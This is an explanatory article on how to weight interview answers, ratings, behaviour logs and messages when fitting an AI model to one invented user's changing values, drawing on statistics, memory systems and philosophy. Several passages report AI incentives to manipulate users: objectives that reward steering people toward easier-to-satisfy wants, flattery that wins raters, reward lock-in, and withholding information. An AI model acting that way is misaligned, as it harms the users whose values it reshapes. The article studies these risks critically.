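# Weighting different kinds of data when fitting an AI model to one person's changing values

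## What is weighted, and where the weights act

Developers can fit an AI model to one person by using records of that person to adjust it until its answers and advice suit them rather than an average user. The records include interview answers, ratings, purchases, calendar entries, messages and photographs. They differ in age, in the circumstances that produced them and sometimes in who wrote them. Weighting means counting some records more than others in the model's estimate. Statisticians have long weighted survey responses and data from old clinical trials. Assistants that draw on a user's mail, photos and past conversations raise the same problem for a single person, whose priorities may change as the records accumulate.

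### Values, preferences and data streams

A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as honesty or time with family. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as stable principles that shape how people make decisions and resolve trade-offs. They measure values with a 57-item questionnaire in which respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar a described person is to themselves. The ratings are averaged to give a score for each of 19 values, relative to the respondent's own mean. A value with a negative score is therefore less important to the respondent than their values are on average, but it may still be important to them.

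A preference is narrower than a value. It ranks particular options, such as one reply above another, or a Saturday at the office above a Saturday at home. Preferences are only loose evidence of values, because different values can produce the same choice. Someone may go to the office on Saturday out of ambition, or to pay for a family holiday.

A data stream is a set of records of one kind from one origin, such as ratings or interview answers. A model for one person needs several streams, because the strengths of one can make up for the weaknesses of another. Interview answers can address values directly, but people won't do an interview every week. Records of behaviour can number in the thousands, but they don't include the reasons for it. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives an example of this problem in Google's assistant, which can combine a user's Gmail, Photos,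 YouTube and Search data. Hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead the assistant to assume that the user loves golf, when the user is there out of love for a son who plays.

Decent evidence shows that both sorts of stream carry information. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that simulated consumers predicted better when given the person's interview transcript as well as demographics. Richer interviews conducted by an AI moderator showed no advantage over a fixed questionnaire in predicting ratings or rankings. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues in which agents built from interviews and surveys reproduced people's survey answers at 86% of the rate at which those people reproduced their own. *LUNAR* (2026) found that adding behaviour logs substantially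 improved personalised answers in nearly every model tested, but the queries were about things like hotel bookings and train tickets, which involve preferences more than values. None of these studies shows how to combine streams that disagree.

In this example, a developer has scored every record about an invented user, Ana, on how far she puts family time above career. The scale runs from 0 (career always first) to 10 (family always first).

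| Data stream | Records | Average score | Share of total, equal weight per record | Share of total, equal weight per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview answers from 14 months ago | 20 | 7 | 0.6% | 25% |
| Choices between replies over the past year | 120 | 6 | 3.8% | 25% |
| Behavioural records | 3,000 | 3 | 95.1% | 25% |
| Messages from last week's work deadline | 15 | 2 | 0.5% | 25% |

With equal weight per record, the average is 3.1, and Ana looks like someone who puts work first. With equal weight per stream, it is 4.5, close to the middle. Neither rule has a justification yet, and both averages depend on how the developer organises the records, even when nothing about Ana changes. If the developer condensed the 3,000 behavioural records into 365 daily summaries with the same average, the per-record average would rise from 3.1 to 3.8. If the developer instead split them into separate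 streams for purchases, calendar entries and clicks, each averaging 3, the per-stream average would fall from 4.5 to 4.0.

### From choices to a training loss

Ana's 120 choices do not start out as scores. Each consists of a prompt, two replies and a note of which reply Ana picked. The usual bridge from such choices to a number is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, write in the form now standard for language models:

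P(Ana picks a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward, a hidden number for how much Ana likes a reply. If two replies have equal rewards, she has a 50% chance of choosing either. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. To fit the model, the developer adjusts r to make Ana's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and choices alone cannot determine where Ana sits on a 0–10 scale. The model also assumes that r stays the same across all the choices. Son and colleagues point out that if Ana's priorities changed during the year, the change shows up in the data as noise.

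Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. It defines a reply's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the model being tuned and its probability under a fixed reference model. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a training loss with one term per choice. Each term falls as the tuned model shifts probability from the rejected reply to the chosen one.

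### The general objective

A loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction departs from a record. Interview scores might call for squared error, choices for the Bradley-Terry loss, and so on by stream. The general objective adds them all up, each with its own weight:

minimise over θ: Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) + λ D(θ, θ₀)

θ is the estimate of what the person values, or the model parameters that encode it; ℓᵢ is the loss on record i and wᵢ the weight of that record. The last term is a pull towards a prior θ₀, which may be the average of similar people or the model as it was before fitting. D measures the distance from that prior and λ the strength of the pull. Each weight is in turn a product:

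wᵢ = type × representativeness × age × authorship

The type factor reflects how reliably that kind of evidence tracks values. Representativeness measures whether the situation behind the record resembles the person's life in general, age measures how long ago the record arose, and authorship measures how likely it is that the person produced it. Because the factors are multiplied, a zero on any one conveniently removes the record, however good the others are. Multiplication also assumes that the factors do not interact, which may well be false. For example, a click could go stale in weeks and a considered interview answer in years, in which case the age factor needs a different rate for each type.

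The weighted sum has a precedent in the power prior, a method from 2000 that lets a clinical trial borrow data from earlier ones. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for several datasets, which raises the likelihood of each old dataset (the probability that the model assigns to it) to a power between 0 and 1 and multiplies the results together with an initial prior. Taking negative logarithms turns the powers into weights and the product into the sum above. A power of 0 discards a dataset, and a power of 1 pools it fully with the current data.

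This leaves open the size of the weights. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) notes that for any fixed power the method strikes an optimal compromise between ignoring the old data and using all of it, but that the right power has been an open question from the start. A developer can't just let the optimiser choose the weights together with θ, because if losses cannot be negative, it can minimise the total loss by setting every weight to zero. Chen and colleagues review methods that avoid this problem and learn the weights from the data, mostly by trusting an old dataset less the more it conflicts with the current trial. But a trial's current patients define what the analysis is about, whereas Ana has four conflicting streams of data, and no statistical rule determines which of them should be treated as the current trial.

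With squared error throughout, the objective has a simple solution, a weighted average in which the prior counts as λ extra records:

θ = (Σ wᵢxᵢ + λθ₀) / (Σ wᵢ + λ)

The weights' total therefore matters as well as their ratios. Suppose the group average is 5 and λ is 20. If each of Ana's streams has a total weight of 1, the estimate is 4.9, and Ana's data barely affect it. Scaling the same weights up until they sum to 3,155, the number of records, moves the estimate to 4.5.

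### Effective sample size

Unequal weights cost precision, because an estimate that leans on a few records inherits their noise. The standard measure of the cost is the effective sample size, due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of records when all weights are equal, and is smaller otherwise. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for correcting biased samples, explains it as roughly the number of independent observations that would give the same variance as the weighted sample. Records with weights near zero are "nearly discarded", according to *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025).

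For Ana, equal weight per record gives an effective sample size of 3,155. Equal weight per stream gives about 128, because 35 records then have half the total weight, and each deadline message counts as much as 200 behavioural records. The larger effective sample size is not a reason to prefer equal weight per record, because the formula uses only the weights. It does not account for whether 3,000 behavioural records all reflect the same work schedule, or whether they measure the right thing, so a large effective sample size can accompany a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

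A stream's effective sample size, taken alone, also stays the same if every weight in the stream is multiplied by 0.01. Chen and colleagues use the same name for a different count for borrowed data, the power times the number of records. By that count, 3,000 records at a power of 0.01 are worth about 30. Their count is the useful one for judging how much influence a stream will have relative to the prior or other streams.

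### Three places where weights act

The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups personalisation methods into three families: describing the user in the prompt, retrieving records about the user when a question comes in, and training on the user's data. All three involve weighting, but normally only training has the weights written as explicit numbers in the code.

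In training, the weight multiplies a record's term in the loss. Son and colleagues apply this to DPO, giving older records less weight. In their experiments with simulated changes of preference, the tuned models did better than models trained without such weights. However, Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that loss weights affect deep networks early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can fit all the training data. The likely reason is that a record the network already fits well contributes almost no gradient, so even a large weight has little effect. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern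 in image classifiers after several hundred passes through the data. Fine-tuning on preferences usually stops after a few passes, so the fading may be milder there, but a large model can quickly memorise a few hundred records from one person. Developers should therefore check that the trained model's behaviour reflects the weights they set.

The second place is the choice of records that go into the prompt. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, reports that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed the model's window of a million tokens by orders of magnitude. Something has to select, and a record left out has a weight of zero for that answer. *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment with simulated townspeople, introduced a selection rule that became a model for many later systems:

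score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency decays exponentially with the time since the system last retrieved the record, so each retrieval resets the decay. Importance is a language model's rating from 1 to 10, and relevance is the similarity between the record and the current situation. The system rescales all three to between 0 and 1 and passes the highest-scoring records to the model. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) observe in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* that all three weights (the α's) are 1 in the released code, and that most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme.

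Setting all three weights to 1 is still a choice about which parts of Ana's life count most. Suppose Ana asks whether to take on a weekend shift. An old interview answer might score 0 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.7 for relevance, a total of 1.6. A message from the deadline week might score 1, 0.4 and 0.9, a total of 2.3, and go into the prompt first. If the weight on importance were tripled, the interview answer would go in first, by 3.4 to 3.1. Including everything doesn't solve the problem, even when it all fits. Poole and Jahanbakhsh multiplied each value's questionnaire score by its relevance to the query and put only the top two values in the prompt, along with a note of relevant values that the user ranks low. The answers matched users' values better than when the prompt held the full profile of 19 values.

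The third place is the rule for updating a memory store, the file of facts that an assistant keeps about its user. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model extracts facts from each exchange, compares each new fact with the ten most similar stored ones, and then chooses to add, update, delete or do nothing. It deletes memories that the new information contradicts. LightMem, another such system, follows written instructions, reprinted in *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), to keep the more recent entry and delete the older one when the two directly conflict. If Ana's store held the interview as the single sentence "puts family before career", one message from the deadline week saying the opposite could cause the system to delete it. The twenty interview answers would then have no weight, and an estimate based on that week's messages would be 2, lower than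 either average in the table.

Such a deletion is also hard to reverse. *MoM* (2026) describes a user who raises a client's budget from $30,000 to $50,000, then a week later says the change was an error. A store that overwrites old entries no longer has the $30,000 figure, while an archive that keeps everything may return an outdated one. *MoM* proposes recording which entry replaced which, and keeping both entries when nothing settles a conflict between them.

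Mem0, the company behind the first of these systems, has since reversed its rule. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting and deleting had destroyed useful context, and that the new version only adds facts. Its score on questions about updated knowledge rose from 79.5 to 93.6 on one benchmark. But keeping both the old and the new fact postpones the weighting until retrieval, where the system is still weak. On a larger benchmark, with histories of a million tokens, it scored 35.7 on resolving contradictions, its lowest result in ten categories. In the same release, Mem0 also chose not to weight statements by who made them, and the system stores the assistant's own statements "with equal weight".

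ChatGPT's memory similarly treats data differently by type. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, new in its current form in June 2026, that rewrites what the assistant remembers about a user to supply the "freshest, most relevant context". According to OpenAI's help page, saved memories stay until the user deletes them, whereas details from past chats can change as the system revises what is useful to remember. ChatGPT therefore keeps a sentence Ana asked it to save until she deletes it, but may drop a remark she made in passing at the next rewrite.

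## Whose values count: the earlier, the present or the considered self

Suppose two of Ana's data streams are perfectly accurate. Her true position between career and family was 7 when she gave the interview 14 months ago, and 2 last week. More data won't help the developer choose between these numbers, because both are correct. The right target is 2 if the model should serve Ana as she is now, or 7 if it should serve the Ana who first agreed to use it.

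Setting any weight therefore means judging how much the record reveals about the target and how much the self it describes should count. If the target is Ana's present values, an old interview answer deserves a high weight if her values have barely changed since, and hardly any if they have changed a lot. If the target is her original values, the answer deserves a high weight in both cases. A developer who has not chosen a target cannot say whether they have reduced the weight of old records too much or too little.

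There are at least five candidates:

- **Present values:** what Ana treats as important now.
- **Values at the outset:** what she treated as important when she started using the assistant.
- **An average over time:** some blend of her past, present and perhaps future values.
- **Considered values:** what she would endorse after reflecting with accurate information.
- **Values about change:** how she wants her own priorities to develop, such as a wish to care less about promotion.

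### When the AI can change the person

An assistant that talks to Ana every day may change her values as well as observe them. The choice of which values to target then affects what the assistant has an incentive to do to her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this formally. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

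Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state at each step, which covers anything that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same event can therefore get different scores in different states, and the model does not specify which score counts. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

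In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired.

| Who is judging | AI does nothing | AI nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
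| Energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

Diana starts out tired, and the AI plans three steps ahead. If it scores each step by Diana's judgement at that moment, nudging three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so the AI nudges. If it scores every step by her judgement at the start, nudging three times earns −300 and doing nothing still earns 30, so the AI leaves her alone. The two objectives lead to opposite acts, though each is faithful to something Diana wants.

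The same numbers also describe Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this now, but exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Many people would favour the nudge for Diana and oppose the exposure for Bob. But the two cases have identical states, actions and rewards, so no objective that depends only on these can give the favoured answer in both. The developer also has to judge which self's values should count.

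Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | With tired Diana, the AI | When it rewards changing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step, about that step | Nudges | When later gains repay the initial cost |
| Final | The person at the end, about everything | Nudges | When it can produce a final self who approves |
| Initial | The person at the start, about everything | Does nothing | When the first self's goals require it |
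| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have become without the AI | Does nothing | When those selves' goals require it |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI must leave their development unaltered | Does nothing | Never |
| Myopic | The present person, about the next step only | Does nothing | When the change pays off at once |
| Privileged | One self that the developer declares correct | Depends on the self chosen | When that self's goals require it |
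| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Does nothing | Only when no possible self loses by it |

Developers already use some of these objectives without deliberately choosing them. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time comes close to optimising the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. For Diana, nudging over H steps yields 100H − 200 and doing nothing yields 10H, so nudging yields more when H is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, the change is optimal over a long enough planning horizon, however much reward is lost at first.

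Training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final objective, since raters judge a reply after reading it, so flattery that wins the rater over counts as a success. Planning only one step ahead does not solve the problem, because clickbait gets clicks immediately even if users trust the system less afterward.

The initial objective is less safe than it looks. If Diana had started out energised, an AI following it would nudge her indefinitely, and nudge her back whenever she lapsed. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodic retraining may not break it, because a person whom the AI has kept in one state may ask to stay there. The objective can also push people away from their first values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI serving that ambition would coax him into becoming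 a poet and keep him one, even though he would then hate the life.

The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid these outcomes. ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as inaction, and then picks one that the AI cannot improve for any self without making it worse for another. Inaction is often the only policy that passes, and it is hard to define for an assistant that someone consults all day. The toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They assume that the AI knows every reward function exactly, so better measurement would not remove the conflict.

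### Weights for past, present and future selves

The real-time objective adds tired Diana's −100 to energised Diana's 100, as though the two used the same scale and had an equal say. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends the idea of a common scale but lets the selves have unequal says. Pettigrew treats a person as something like a company whose members are that person's past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. In slightly simplified notation, the value of an act a is:

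V(a) = Σₛ P(s) Σᵢ αᵢ Uᵢ(a, s)

P(s) is the probability the present self gives to the world turning out in way s, Uᵢ is how highly self i values the result, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights sum to 1 and can vary with s. The formula uses only present beliefs because they should already incorporate whatever the person learned earlier. Pettigrew holds that present values do not incorporate earlier ones in this way, so earlier values can keep their own weight.

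Aneri, one of the book's characters, must choose between work as a conservation officer and as a police officer. She values self-direction enough to find police work frustrating today, but expects the job to make her value conformity more. Suppose she rates conservation at 7, now and later, and police work at 4 now and 8 once the job has changed her. If her future self has weight w, police work scores 4(1 − w) + 8w, so it beats conservation only when w is above 0.75. Pettigrew intends the rule for Aneri's own use. An assistant that applied it for her with a large w could have the same incentive as it would under the real-time objective, to steer her towards whatever life would make her easiest to satisfy.

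Pettigrew finds very few rational constraints on the weights. Instead he offers considerations about how closely the present self is connected to another self, through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices. Blandine, for instance, spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago her values suddenly changed, and she now wants to study physics. Pettigrew argues that she may still give her abandoned ambition some weight, because her place at university depends on work her earlier selves did for the sake of music. Many philosophers would give it none. Pettigrew also argues that in certain cases of this kind, people are obliged to give weight to their past selves.

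In another case, Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values have probably not changed and that fear has come between them and his actions, much as a craving does when someone who cares about their health reaches for chocolate. If so, Bill's present values count against calling a priest, as his past ones do. Brenda, by contrast, converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, so when a car accident later leaves her dying and she calls for a priest, she is acting on new values that are her own. If the deadline came between Ana's values and what she wrote last week, as fear did for Bill, those messages are poor evidence even of her present values.

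Pettigrew also rejects the idea that later approval justifies a choice. In one example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she did not wait. But if she waits, she will value the other child just as highly, and her present preference for waiting breaks the tie. Similarly, if an AI assistant changes its users and they say they are happy with the change, its developer should not take their approval as justification.

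The main complaint about all this is that it settles little. Burri (2022), in a *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Fernando, who can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that in retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's appeal to connectedness favours the present, charitable Fernando. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. The same appeal favours buying the portraits, although one could reasonably think that her later values are better and deserve more weight.

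Pettigrew can reply that he never meant the theory to be complete, and that moral quality can be added to the list of considerations. Burri grants this, and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. This leaves a developer with a sensible formula but no numbers for the α's. Someone has to choose them, and Ana has a better claim to do so than the developer.

### Values a person cannot foresee

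Giving weight to Ana's future values requires some idea of what they will be. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) argues that nobody can have the relevant idea before making some of life's largest choices. A transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise and changes their core values. Paul's example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all recommend it, but their testimony may reflect how the bite changed them. Having a first child can be transformative in the same way. People often try to decide by comparing their current life with an imagined life as a parent, but on Paul's account they cannot imagine that life beforehand.

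Paul proposes that people instead choose by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become in it.

Pettigrew answers that not knowing one's future values is ordinary uncertainty. A person can list the values they might come to have, give each a probability based on what happened to others, and calculate as before. Paul replies that a person who chooses by such statistics defers to other people's values and is alienated from the decision. Pettigrew remains optimistic that the calculation still works. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang argues on separate grounds that choices that lead to a transforming experience pose no special difficulty for standard theories of rational choice.

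Pettigrew seems right about prediction, since a model could learn something from data on other new parents about how Ana's priorities might shift if she had a first child. Paul's worry about authenticity still applies if the model then advises Ana as if the typical parent's values were already hers. A developer can have the model tell Ana the forecast without including it in the target the model is fitted to.

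### Preferences about one's own preferences

Ana may also have views about which of her values should take priority. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such views only indirectly. For example, Diana can dislike a nudge, but she cannot directly rate the change from tired to energised. These meta-preferences are central to Stuart Armstrong's research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer goals from behaviour. The AI does most of the inferring, but people must build in the right assumptions, because the same behaviour fits a rational person with one set of goals and a biased person with another.

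Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison a person makes in their own mental model of a situation, along one dimension, such as being rich rather than poor. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Collect partial preferences as they stand at one time, using short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible, since a long exchange can create preferences that were not there before.
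2. Record how strongly the person holds each one, and reduce the weight of those about extreme or unfamiliar situations.
3. Group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and put them on a common scale.
4. Let meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about.
5. Add everything up into a single utility function, a score for every way the world might go.

Suppose Ana's wish for promotion has a weight of 5 and her wish for evenings at home a weight of 4. If she also wishes that work mattered less to her, step 4 might cut the weight on promotion to 3, and evenings at home would then outweigh it. A weak meta-preference would cut it by less, and promotion might still have the greater weight. Pettigrew rejects theories that give such higher-order wishes a veto for a similar reason. His character Giang values seriousness above all but would like to value frivolity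 a little more, and it would be odd if that mild wish overrode everything else he cares about.

Armstrong's method is meant to produce a tidied version of Ana's present values, well short of ideal ones. It removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but a selfish person's utility function would remain selfish.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the project but objects that people are unreliable at this kind of reasoning and often say things that would be disastrous for an AI to act on. For example, someone might sincerely say they want one simple principle to govern their life, but be miserable under it. The paper also objects that the scheme is mostly designed by hand, an approach that lost out to large models and computing power in fields such as image recognition.

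Armstrong argues that the synthesis guards against disaster by using all of a person's preferences. If one principle led to a bad conclusion, many strong, ordinary preferences would count against it. That helps against conclusions nearly everyone would recognise as terrible, but less with a close call like Ana's. A reader replying to the comments suggests having the system look for cases where its candidate interpretations give different answers, and ask the person about those. The original commenter doubts that people's answers would be good enough for decisions about humanity's whole future, but they are probably good enough for decisions about weekend shifts.

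### Following change or holding to commitments

A static model keeps the goals it learned in training, while a dynamic model updates them as the person changes. The static model's objective is close to what Carroll and colleagues call the initial objective. The dynamic model's is close to their real-time or myopic objective, depending on how far ahead it plans.

The strongest reasons for updating the model as the person's values change are that people learn and that they have a right to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned what he wanted when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns after he might have begun to question them. A static model can also do its job more easily if the user stays the same, which gives it an incentive to withhold information that might change the user's mind.

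However, a model that follows someone's current values closely can end up following their weakest moments. A man who has resolved to exercise every day may only want to go to bed at half past eleven at night, and an assistant that always sides with his strongest current desire does little to help him keep his resolution. A dynamic model also needs to keep collecting data about its user, which takes away some of their privacy. And because it adopts whatever the user comes to want, it can get better results by steering them toward wants that are easier to satisfy.

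Earlier wishes have their best claim when the person meant them to govern later ones, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice. For the sake of her health, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that drops the first request at once has not done what she asked. Most old records contain no such request. In her interview, for example, Ana described what mattered to her but did not ask anyone to hold her to it.

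A reasonable default is therefore to follow changes in a person's values, except for commitments the person made to bind their later self. Even then the person needs some way out, perhaps a waiting period, because Alice may one day have good reasons to change her diet.

### Ana's interview and last week's messages

In Ana's case, the targets lead to quite different uses of the same two streams. The last column still assumes that both streams are accurate.

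| Target | Interview from 14 months ago | Last week's messages | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values | Counts as far as her values have persisted | Main evidence, unless the deadline distorted them | 2 |
| Values at the outset | Main evidence | Almost no weight | 7 |
| Average over time | Speaks for the earlier period | Speak for one week | 4.5 or 6.9 |
| Considered values | Useful if she answered after reflection | A reason to ask her | Unknown until she answers |
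| Values about change | Search for what she hoped to become | Search for regret or approval | Depends on what she says |

The average has two estimates because the developer must decide what to average. Giving the two selves equal weight produces 4.5. Giving every week equal weight produces 6.9, assuming that Ana stayed at 7 until the deadline, because the deadline week was one of about 61.

For an assistant that gives everyday advice, present values are the most defensible starting point, and Ana's considered view can correct them. The messages should then get a high weight only if they show what she now values, and the deadline is a good reason to doubt that they do. The easiest way to find out is to ask her, briefly and without suggesting an answer, whether putting work first last week reflected how she wants to live. The developer should have the assistant wait until the deadline has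 passed, because the pressure behind the messages may also affect her answer.

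## Types of feedback and how noisy each one is

A developer who has decided to serve Ana's present values still should not count an interview answer and a click equally, because one may reflect her values much more closely than the other. The type factor in each record's weight is meant to capture that difference. The usual method comes from robotics, where researchers give each type of feedback a number for how reliably it reflects the person's goals.

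### Every record as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Sometimes the person can see the whole set, such as two replies on a screen. Sometimes the set is implicit: someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. A grounding function links each option to the outcome it leads to, because a model can assign a reward to an outcome but not to a button press. If each option leads to one outcome, the probability that the person picks option c is:

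P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the outcome that c leads to, and the sum runs over all the options. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person's choices follow what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they pick the best option almost every time. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for a good enough option. If the developer knows only how far the person's choices fall short of the best reward on average, this formula adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger average shortfall means a lower β.

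| Feedback from Ana | Her options | Outcomes | Probability of what she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: she picks reply a over reply b | The two replies | The replies themselves | exp(βr(a)) / [exp(βr(a)) + exp(βr(b))] |
| Demonstration: she plans her own Saturday | Every Saturday she could have planned | The day as planned | exp(βr(her plan)) / Σ exp(βr(plan)) over all plans |
| Stop: she halts the assistant while it moves a family dinner to make room for meetings | Stopping it or letting it finish | The calendar as it stood, or as it would have become | exp(βr(halted)) / [exp(βr(halted)) + exp(βr(finished))] |

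The comparison row is the Bradley-Terry model with β added; the version without it assumes that β is 1.

Interview answers fit the scheme too, as choices among things Ana could have said. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, if Ana says that family matters more to her than promotion, she has chosen not to make the stronger claim that promotion does not matter at all. But the developer has to guess the implicit sets. If Ana's manager ordered her in on Saturday, staying home was never among her options, so her presence at the office reveals little about her values.

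### How β acts as a weight

Suppose the developer is considering two hypotheses, that Ana puts family first or that she puts career first. A family-friendly reply has a reward 1 higher than its rival under the family hypothesis and 1 lower under the career hypothesis. Ana picks the family-friendly reply. With β = 2, she had an 88% chance of doing so under the family hypothesis and a 12% chance under the career hypothesis, so her choice multiplies the odds in favour of family by 7.4. With β = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, and her choice multiplies the odds by only 1.65. It would take four such choices to multiply them by 7.4.

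In this symmetrical case, each choice moves the log-odds by β, so β is exactly the weight of the record. Four choices at β = 0.5 would match one at β = 2 if they all agreed, but they seldom do. At β = 0.5, Ana goes against her own values 38% of the time, and those choices cancel others. On average, counting her mistakes, a choice at β = 2 moves the log-odds in the right direction by 1.52, and a choice at β = 0.5 moves it by 0.12. The developer therefore needs about a dozen noisy choices, on average, to replace one reliable one.

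Jeon and colleagues combine types by multiplying the probabilities of all the records, using the β of each record's type. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of losses like the general objective, except that β is inside each loss, whereas w multiplies the loss. Doubling w doubles a record's pull whatever the model currently predicts. A high β makes the pull depend more on the prediction. A choice the model already explains then has almost no pull, while one that contradicts the model pulls with nearly the full force of β. Setting β too high is therefore harmful because it gives Ana's mistakes too much pull.

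### Measuring β against known rewards

Developers used to set β to 1 or another constant for every type of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether this mattered. Their experiments used a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, each with its own reward. To calibrate β, they gave a simulated person four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They then inferred a new reward from five more pieces of feedback.

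The calibration recovered β to within about 0.06 on average for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. When feedback was very noisy, the fitted β gave much better inferences than the default of 1, and about the same inferences as the true β. Fitting β also helped when the simulated person was systematically biased. For someone both short-sighted and fixated on extremes, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random. Fitting β did not help when the person was too optimistic about what would happen.

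Ghosal and colleagues then ran a user study in which seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. They calibrated β on four of the functions and tested on the one left out. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The largest gain came when the system could also choose which type of feedback to ask for. With only seven people and one interface, the study's values of β shouldn't be reused for other people, but it shows that one person can have quite different values for two types of feedback.

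The more informative type also depended on β. When the simulated person was equally reliable at everything, it was demonstrations at high β and comparisons at low β. Suppose Ana is choosing among ten plans for Saturday. One is best if she puts family first, another is best if she puts career first, and the other eight have a reward 1 lower than the best in either case. At β = 0.5, she picks one of those eight 75% of the time, and the developer learns nothing about which comes first. At β = 5, this happens only 5% of the time. Asking her to compare the family-first and career-first plans avoids the problem, provided the developer knows which two to show her.

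### Why overestimating β is worse

Suppose Ana's true β is 0.5 and she makes five choices between family-friendly and career-friendly replies. There is a 28% chance that most of them go against her values. If three do, a developer who has β right ends up with odds of 1.65 to 1 for the wrong hypothesis, which later records can easily reverse. A developer who assumes that β is 5 ends up with odds of 148 to 1 for the wrong hypothesis. If Ana instead makes no mistakes but the developer assumes that β is 0.5, five choices give odds of 12 to 1 for the right hypothesis, so the developer is less confident than they could be but is not misled.

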